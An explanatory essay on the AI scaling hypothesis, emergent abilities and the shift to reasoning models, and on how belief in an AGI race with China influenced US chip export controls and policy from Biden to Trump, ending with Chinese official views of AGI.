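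Sutskever later gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the words "the murderer is" and a name. To predict the name reliably, a model has to understand the plot and the clues. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team described the same idea in terms of compression, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. The best way to compress a long table of planets' positions is to discover the law of gravity and calculate the positions from it.

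Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued the opposing side with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). An octopus listens in on an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which messages usually follow which, and eventually it can impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody can learn what words mean from their form alone.

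One later experiment suggests that a model can learn more from form than they allowed. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Although the model had never seen a board, the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Othello is far simpler than the world, however, and the lists contained everything needed to work out its rules.

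Another objection is that people write many false things. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked models 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned the misconceptions better. Further training has since made models much more reliable, but training on prediction alone still rewards a model for repeating a common mistake. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers said in 2026 that a low loss does not prove accuracy.

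The novel example is also incomplete. The murderer's name is one word in perhaps a hundred thousand, so a model that never learned to solve murders would predict words almost as well on average. Whether training on text teaches a model to reason depends on how often reasoning improves its predictions, and on whether a simpler method would work nearly as well. Researchers couldn't determine this from the scaling law, so they had to build the models and test them.

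### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and then improved sharply.

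These jumps seemed to support the threshold view, because if arithmetic could appear abruptly, then general intelligence might too. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps usually came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a task has a ten-digit answer, and that a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with scale:

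| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models improve, their scores on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer stay near zero for a long time and then jump. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or nearly so. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement was smooth. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by marking them more harshly.

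Their criticism doesn't apply to every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu and Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. And sometimes only a fully correct answer is useful. One wrong step invalidates a proof, so a smooth rise in the reliability of each step can still produce an abrupt change in what people can do with a model.

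OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described such a change in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, that model began to solve them one after another. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would come with which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If the loss is measured in the usual units, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token of OpenAI's code rose only from about 40% to 47%.

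But the relationship may not be causal. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the story but points out that nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

### Progress that money could buy

In 2016, a company that wanted AGI needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. The scaling law suggested that the obstacle was instead the price of a big enough computer. An engineer could train a series of small models, fit a line to their losses and predict the loss of a much larger one. *Scaling Laws*, by danielxmed, explains that this regularity is why companies will risk a year of a computing cluster's time on such a forecast. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

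People who accepted the scaling hypothesis could also estimate when AGI would arrive. Cotra made such a forecast in 2020, and Astral Codex Ten credits her with seeing early that progress in algorithms could be measured in the same units as progress in hardware, as a multiple of the available compute. Aschenbrenner used the same method in *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute and algorithms were each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold a year together. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to that from a preschooler to a clever high-school student. He expected another leap of that size by 2027, and wrote that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

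These trend lines seemed to show how to reach AGI. Rivals could compare their positions by counting chips and data centres, and whoever spent more could expect to get there sooner. Chips were also something physical that governments could restrict, and the United States began to limit China's access to advanced chips in 2022.

But the law does not imply that the leader will dominate. By the 2020 formula, a country with twice its rival's compute gets a loss only 3.4% lower. A decisive advantage would require either a sudden jump in ability at the right moment or AI that speeds up its own development, and the formula includes neither.

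Spending has also achieved less than the scaling trends suggested. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) identifies only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now costs, and judges that three of them have had little success. Meta is the clearest example, since it had the chips and the cash, but dysfunction and changes of leadership held it back.

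### Doubts about size alone

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. So the threshold view's claim about scaling was a minority opinion among researchers at about the time it was becoming common in Washington. The result is hard to interpret, because respondents could disagree about what counted as a current approach, and the approaches in use were changing at the time.

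By late 2024, making models larger seemed to be working less well. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that companies had spent a year releasing surprisingly strong small models, but no large ones that were dramatically better than before. Anthropic had promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for 2024 but never released it. Sutskever told a conference in December that pretraining would end because "we have but one internet", and companies had already used most of it. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, but withdrew it within months.

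Companies turned to reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind had begun with. The model tries a mathematics problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely. OpenAI released its first "reasoning model", o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a version of the method four months later. DeepSeek took a model it had already pretrained and trained it further using only reinforcement learning, with no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%.

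Kaplan published figures in December 2026 that separate the two kinds of progress. The capability scores below are based on Anthropic's in-house version of an Epoch AI index and are taken from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
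| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, and it scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The contrast was even greater on ARC, a set of visual puzzles François Chollet designed to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them and an early version of o3 solved 76%. Chollet had said for years that bigger models alone would not do well on his puzzles, and he was right, but he also accepted that o3 was a real advance.

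Progress sped up after the change of method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning has its own limits. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write a million tokens on a long programming job and then learn only whether it succeeded. Reinforcement learning also needs a good pretrained model to start from, because if the model never produces a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce.

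Pretraining then began to improve again. OpenAI's record shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. The loss falls steeply from GPT-5.3 on, and METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration refers to this period. Mowshowitz also reports Toby Ord's concern that the steep fall might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, but doubts it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. He thinks AI's contribution could grow as soon as 2027, if models start to find simple improvements to pretraining that people have missed, as they did in mathematics.

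### Compute or better algorithms?

The original scaling law described how loss changes with compute when the method stays roughly fixed. The companies have changed both at once, and Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is less than a thousand times the roughly 10<sup>23</sup> used for GPT-3. By the 2020 formula, that increase would have lowered their loss by at most 29%. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the second author of the scaling-law paper, made the same point that day and added that compute was still an important foundation for AI research, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

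It is hard to say how much credit each deserves, because some algorithms are worth having only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company without enough computing power for the larger run would barely notice the improvement and might never adopt the design.

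Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental compute to the power of 0.45. If AI quadruples the labour while compute stays the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, compared with 4 times if compute quadruples too. METR had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the added compute.

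These findings matter for the race because a rival can get an idea from a published paper or a departing employee, but has to buy or make every chip. If ideas matter most, leads should be short. In late 2026 Microsoft tested its own pretrained model on OpenAI's data and got a loss of 0.819, about level with the model underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though well behind OpenAI's newest model. But if finding ideas requires huge numbers of experiments, the companies with the most compute may keep finding them first.

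### Which form of the hypothesis has held up?

The narrowest claim, that loss falls predictably as compute and data increase, has held up well, apart from corrections to how companies should divide their compute. The claim that lower loss brings broader ability has also held up better than most critics expected. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) recall in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that GPT-3 struggled to find rhymes or multiply three-digit numbers. Five years later its successors won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

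The claim that enlarging pretrained models is enough on its own has held up worst. Larger pretrained models do not account for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025. The 76% in the AAAI survey were right if they meant that a new kind of training would be needed, but probably too pessimistic if they meant that the whole approach was close to its limit. With reinforcement learning added, the same basic networks have kept improving, and faster than before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, even find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

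Amodei's broader version of the hypothesis, from about 2017, has held up best. It allowed for any objective that a model could keep improving at, and the companies now combine the two he had in mind, prediction and reward. But because it allows for new objectives and better algorithms, it is much less useful for forecasting than a straight line on a graph. It gives good reason to expect that more compute and research will keep making AI more capable, but it can't be used to calculate how much of either would produce AGI. Current models are also so uneven in ability that people disagree about how far away AGI is.

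## How did the view reach Washington?

American officials worried about losing to China in AI for several years before many of them talked about AGI. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American fears of losing the race began with that plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon said in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the contest might matter more than the space race.

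According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". Two years before he told it, Altman had used nearly the same phrase to describe to Elon Musk the laboratory he wanted to start.

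Other companies had more ordinary concerns about China or more ordinary products to sell. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if it restricted American work on facial recognition, Chinese companies would pull ahead. Palantir, which sells data software to armies, and Scale AI wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that the winner would be the country that put new technology to military use most quickly and effectively. His claim was about adoption and would hold no matter who invented the technology. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

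Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In their 2021 report, the commissioners warned that the country was not ready to compete with China and called for more research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. At the commission's summit that July, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned of dangers that people could fear without believing in AGI: mass surveillance, automated disinformation, and rivals who could use their hold on supply chains to coerce other countries (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021).

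### The chip controls of October 2022

The first major policy came on 7 October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the Commerce Department began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines to China. It would normally refuse licences for machines going to advanced factories owned by Chinese companies. The department also claimed authority over many chips made abroad, because their makers relied on American technology. The first Trump administration had started using this legal method against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Its earlier ban had failed when suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports.

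The official reason for the export controls was military. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to abuse human rights. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, though one official cited China's goal of leading the world in AI and linked it to surveillance and modernising the army.

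Outside analysts immediately saw a wider purpose, as the title of CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* suggests. Sullivan himself had given them some evidence three weeks before the announcement, in another speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in technologies such as chips, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

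The Japan Times (2023) reported a "second agenda" of arms control at the Pentagon and the National Security Council. If the Chinese army could not get the chips, it might develop AI weapons more slowly, which would give governments time to agree on rules for them.

The best evidence that a first-mover belief mattered comes from the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 history of Biden's China policy, which draws on interviews with his officials. The officials thought that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were all close to revolutions, and that the countries that acquired them first would gain disproportionately. This was one of the assessments behind the whole China strategy, so it probably influenced the chip controls too. The view Carnegie describes is closer to the weak form of the claim than to Aschenbrenner's, because it covered three technologies and predicted a disproportionate gain rather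 than permanent dominance.

The breadth of the controls fits more than one motive. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) reports one chip analyst's surprise that American companies could not sell AI chips to China at all. A government would have imposed such a ban if it wanted to hold back Chinese AI in general, or if it cared only about the Chinese army but doubted that it could track chips after they were sold to civilians.

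Events around Taiwan affected the timing of the controls, which Biden had approved by early 2022. That August, China fired missiles into the sea around the island in response to a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises had "clarified" the need to act quickly.

Ben Buchanan, who worked on technology policy in the White House and became Biden's special adviser on AI, later cited the controls as evidence that the White House had been thinking about AI before ChatGPT. He said this in a December 2024 discussion published by The Cipher Brief (2024). He had been asked whether the administration's AI policies were consistent, so he had a reason to present the early decisions as parts of one plan.

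### The people who wrote the policy

Most of the thinking behind the controls came from Schmidt's commission and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that "we realized we had a chokepoint" in the supply of chips, and that the first Trump administration had shown how to use it. At CSET, Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to control chips and chip-making machines. Jason Matheny was CSET's director at the time. By 2021 all five were working for Biden. Their first assignment was the machines, and they later extended the plan to the AI chips themselves.

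Some of this group had links to the people who first argued that superintelligence could decide everything. Matheny had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million, also gave $55 million to start CSET in 2019. The foundation funded RAND, which Matheny has run since 2022, and the Horizon fellowships, which placed people who knew about AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

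It is well documented that people familiar with Bostrom's arguments helped write American chip policy, but it is less clear whether those arguments determined the policy. Many officials with no interest in superintelligence wanted to keep advanced chips from a military rival, and the campaign against Huawei was under way before any of the five joined the Biden administration. The Horizon fellows' influence is even harder to assess, because a list of where they worked doesn't show which decisions they changed.

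The technology analyst Paul Triolo, a strong critic of the controls, thinks the influence was large. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips that train it. The best chips are easier to restrict because very few companies can make them. AI safety researchers first took up the idea to prevent misuse by anyone. In Triolo's account, the worry narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to what China might do if it reached AGI first. He adds that former CSET staff heavily influenced Sullivan. This sequence is plausible, but Triolo gives little direct evidence of what officials said to one another about AGI before October 2022.

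Biden's officials disagreed about how much the controls could achieve. Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department enforced them, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

### AGI becomes an official subject

ChatGPT changed what people in Washington were willing to discuss. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in policy circles after its release: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued for years over whether AGI would come suddenly and whether the first to have it would gain such an advantage, and forecasters such as Cotra had tried to estimate when it would arrive.

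In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner combined all three in *Situational Awareness* and aimed the result at the government. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and make an enormous effort to catch up. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and power stations, and he predicted that the government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay on social media that September, six weeks before her father won the election. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and mainly buys shares in chips, energy and data centres. The fund bets on his forecast, which suggests he believes it, but he also profits if others come to believe it.

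In October 2024, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would improve their AI quickly while keeping chips and chip-making equipment from their rivals. They would use the lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined them. As more countries accepted, the remaining opponents would be better off taking the same offer than fighting. Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" because he disliked the term AGI, but the plan still depends on one side getting the technology first and having time to use it.

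Triolo quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The warning can be reconciled with his later position if, as Aschenbrenner argued, a long enough lead lets whoever is ahead be careful.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the two countries' relations, made an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation to Congress. Rendall and colleagues quote the goal as "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the work its highest priority for supplies. Congress did not set up the programme. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was an adviser to Palantir's chief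 executive and later joined the Trump administration.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) sent a similar proposal to the incoming president in January 2025. Its six-page memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, recommends several Manhattan-style programmes at once, on the grounds that AGI needs less special hardware than the space race did. A general would lead the construction of a computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A committee of scientists would report directly to the president, like the one that promoted radar and the atomic bomb in 1940. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned into weapons.

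SCSP's memo mixes the threshold view with its main alternative. SCSP described AGI as the next general-purpose technology after electrification and digitisation, and said that AI advances through levels, the next of which it expected in 2025. A country one level behind in such a technology can usually catch up. Yet SCSP also promised that the right decisions could "secure dominance for the next century". Two months later Schmidt, SCSP's founder, co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI because China would probably try to sabotage it.

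Biden's officials were by then speaking openly about AGI. In January 2025 Axios reported that every private conversation it had with them about AI came back to China, and that they had calculated every move to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues). In March, Buchanan told the podcaster Ezra Klein that he expected something close to AGI within about four years. He thought it would bring great economic, military and intelligence power, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead.

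Klein's interview with Buchanan is good evidence of what a senior official believed when he left office, but weaker evidence about October 2022, because Buchanan had seen two more years of progress by the time he gave it. The belief also did not commit officials to racing regardless of the consequences. Sullivan, who wanted the largest possible lead, later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the United States and China could "compete like hell" and still keep the rivalry under control through constant diplomacy, even after very powerful AI arrived.

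### Rehearsing the day after

RAND has tried to find out what officials might do if AGI seemed to have arrived. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd and colleagues describe six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants played advisers to the president. Intelligence agencies first told them that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold, which it said amounted to AGI, and wanted the government's help.

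Before discussing what to do, the participants argued about whether the Chinese deadline was realistic and whether the company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such a system would bring a lasting advantage, and they recognised that it could not yet do this. Many favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data.

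The participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice and were more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

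The exercises can't establish that the belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice, because RAND did not assign these beliefs at random. People who already favour confrontation may find the belief attractive. The scenario also built in much of the threshold view by giving China a crash programme and announcing that someone had crossed a threshold. Real officials would first have to decide whether there was a threshold, and the exercises suggest they would disagree.

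### Trump's other finish line

President Trump still wanted to win the AI race, but he changed what winning meant. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The same day, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable Chinese reasoning model. David Sacks, the venture capitalist Trump had put in charge of AI policy, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because Biden had burdened American companies without asking whether China would burden its own.

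In July the administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its statement that winning is "imperative". But several people responsible for the policy doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's.

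This is a race for diffusion, the spread of a technology through the world's economies, and it leads to different decisions about the same chips:

| | If the first to reach AGI wins | If the most widely used technology wins |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for China | Refuse them, because they help China reach AGI | Sell some, so that Chinese developers depend on American hardware |
| Chips for other countries | Limit them, because some may end up in China | Sell as many as possible |
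| Sign of success | Having the most capable model | Having the largest share of the world market |

Biden's last chip rule, in January 2025, followed the first column. Known as the AI diffusion rule, it was meant to limit how many chips reached most of the world. In April, Trump's officials banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. They withdrew the diffusion rule in May, and in August they allowed H20 sales again in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

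A theory of diffusion explains only part of this change. Former officials told The Wire China that export controls had become bargaining chips in trade talks, and that the National Security Council had lost most of the experts who used to manage them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could also take his case directly to the president. Phenomenal World (2025) gives a commercial reason for the change, which is that American technology companies had earned about as much as they could under the restrictions and wanted foreign markets.

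### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump adopted the most ambitious term in the debate, "super intelligence". He told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won about 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change as "ushering in super intelligence".

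The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, justifies the name "Super Intelligence" by saying that today's most advanced systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. For now, though, the term has the same legal definition as artificial intelligence in the existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. That includes a program that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress.

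Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond human ability, which nobody has built. The federal government now uses the word for systems that have existed for decades, so an official who wants to warn about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense has to use a term that also covers spam filters. Hindustan Times links the change in usage more to public opinion than to any forecast, citing a poll in which 71% of Americans wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

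On the day of the order, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal tests, outside audits and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

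Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force is supposed to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Trump set no deadline and gave the force no stated power to enforce the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

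The goal of "continuing to lead" has no end point, because a country can keep leading indefinitely. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins resembles the threshold view, but his administration hasn't said what would count as winning. His policies fit a long commercial and military contest better than a race to build a machine that would end that contest.

### Did industry sell Washington the race?

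Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue in "When the Chips Are Down" (2026) that technology companies promoted the race with China because they gained from it. Lu set out the case in a companion article for Transformer, which Hashim edits. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Lu names Open Philanthropy among the organisations that spread the idea of a race to AGI, so the article is not an obvious defence of its funder. But Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI safety, and people who want stricter safety rules have a reason to discredit an argument that companies use against such rules.

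Companies used the story in their lobbying and political campaigns. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Lu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race while it campaigned against state AI laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that they said would help China. The fund raised over $100 million.

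The argument persuaded both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in AI and Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same. Altman asked them for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years earlier, he had told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the rivalry a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them patronage from their own government and perhaps others.

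But the companies most affected by the chip controls opposed them. Nvidia fought the rules for years, and China's share of its revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024. The three largest American makers of chip equipment hired a well-known lobbyist and sent Congress many letters. The controls were therefore not simply a policy that industry paid for. Anthropic and OpenAI had more to gain from limits on Chinese competitors, but neither had a famous product in October 2022, and the documents attribute the controls to officials and think tanks.

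The officials also had security reasons of their own. China had announced its ambitions in 2017, was modernising its army, and had just fired missiles around Taiwan. Biden's advisers privately told Axios the same things Sullivan said in public, and Sullivan kept defending strong controls after he left the White House. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who thinks the strategy is mistaken, still accepts that it "reflects genuine strategic concerns" (*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*).

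Much of this disagreement comes from conflating two stories, one about a race against China and the other about a race to AGI. Companies did most of their lobbying with the first, which hardly mentioned AGI. Andreessen Horowitz could appeal to Californians' dislike of losing without persuading them that an intelligence explosion was coming. The story about a race to AGI had fewer and more earnest promoters, including Aschenbrenner, Amodei, SCSP and researchers with ties to the AI safety movement, some of whom also profited. But it was inconvenient for the companies that did best under Trump, such as Nvidia, because it was the strongest argument against selling chips to China.

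There is therefore much better evidence that people deliberately promoted the idea of a general AI race than that they promoted the idea of a decisive threshold. There is also better evidence that promotion helped spread the story than that it started it. In earlier work, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the race for global dominance largely a fiction, because the only companies really racing to AGI were mostly American and were racing one another. Whether he is right depends on what China wants, and American officials can sincerely believe they are in a race with China even if China has not entered it.

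By September 2026, some of the people who had promoted the race wanted to slow it down. Amodei called for companies to pace the development of new models, and Altman and Musk supported him. Several industry leaders asked Washington for federal rules. Trump refused, blamed the worries on "negative forces" and repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax.

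## Does China see AGI the same way?

Chinese officials, company founders and scientists talk about AGI in different ways, and few talk about it as Aschenbrenner does. The government mostly wants AI used in factories, offices and public services. Several companies say they want to build AGI, and some of the country's most senior scientists think a mind cannot become general without a body.

### What the government asks for

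China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its main AI policy, "AI Plus", in August 2025. Like the "Internet Plus" programme of 2015, it aims to get a technology into use. It sets targets of 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though the news site Minval notes in its summary of a Foreign Policy article that it is unclear what the percentages measure. AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

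In the 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, the government says it wants to encourage work on AI agents, robots and related technologies, and to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". That sentence sets no deadline. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI.

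The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", because its first two characters describe something with many uses. It could refer to a machine that thinks as broadly as a person, or to one model that both a bank and a hospital can use. Qian thinks it was safe to assume the second meaning when Beijing used the term in 2017. But the new plan mentions AGI and then lists "general-purpose large models" separately in the next sentence, so by AGI the government probably means something more ambitious.

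This ambiguity affects the best-known argument that Beijing wants AGI, made in October 2025 in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. The article traces the goal through speeches and local programmes. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. The city announced measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

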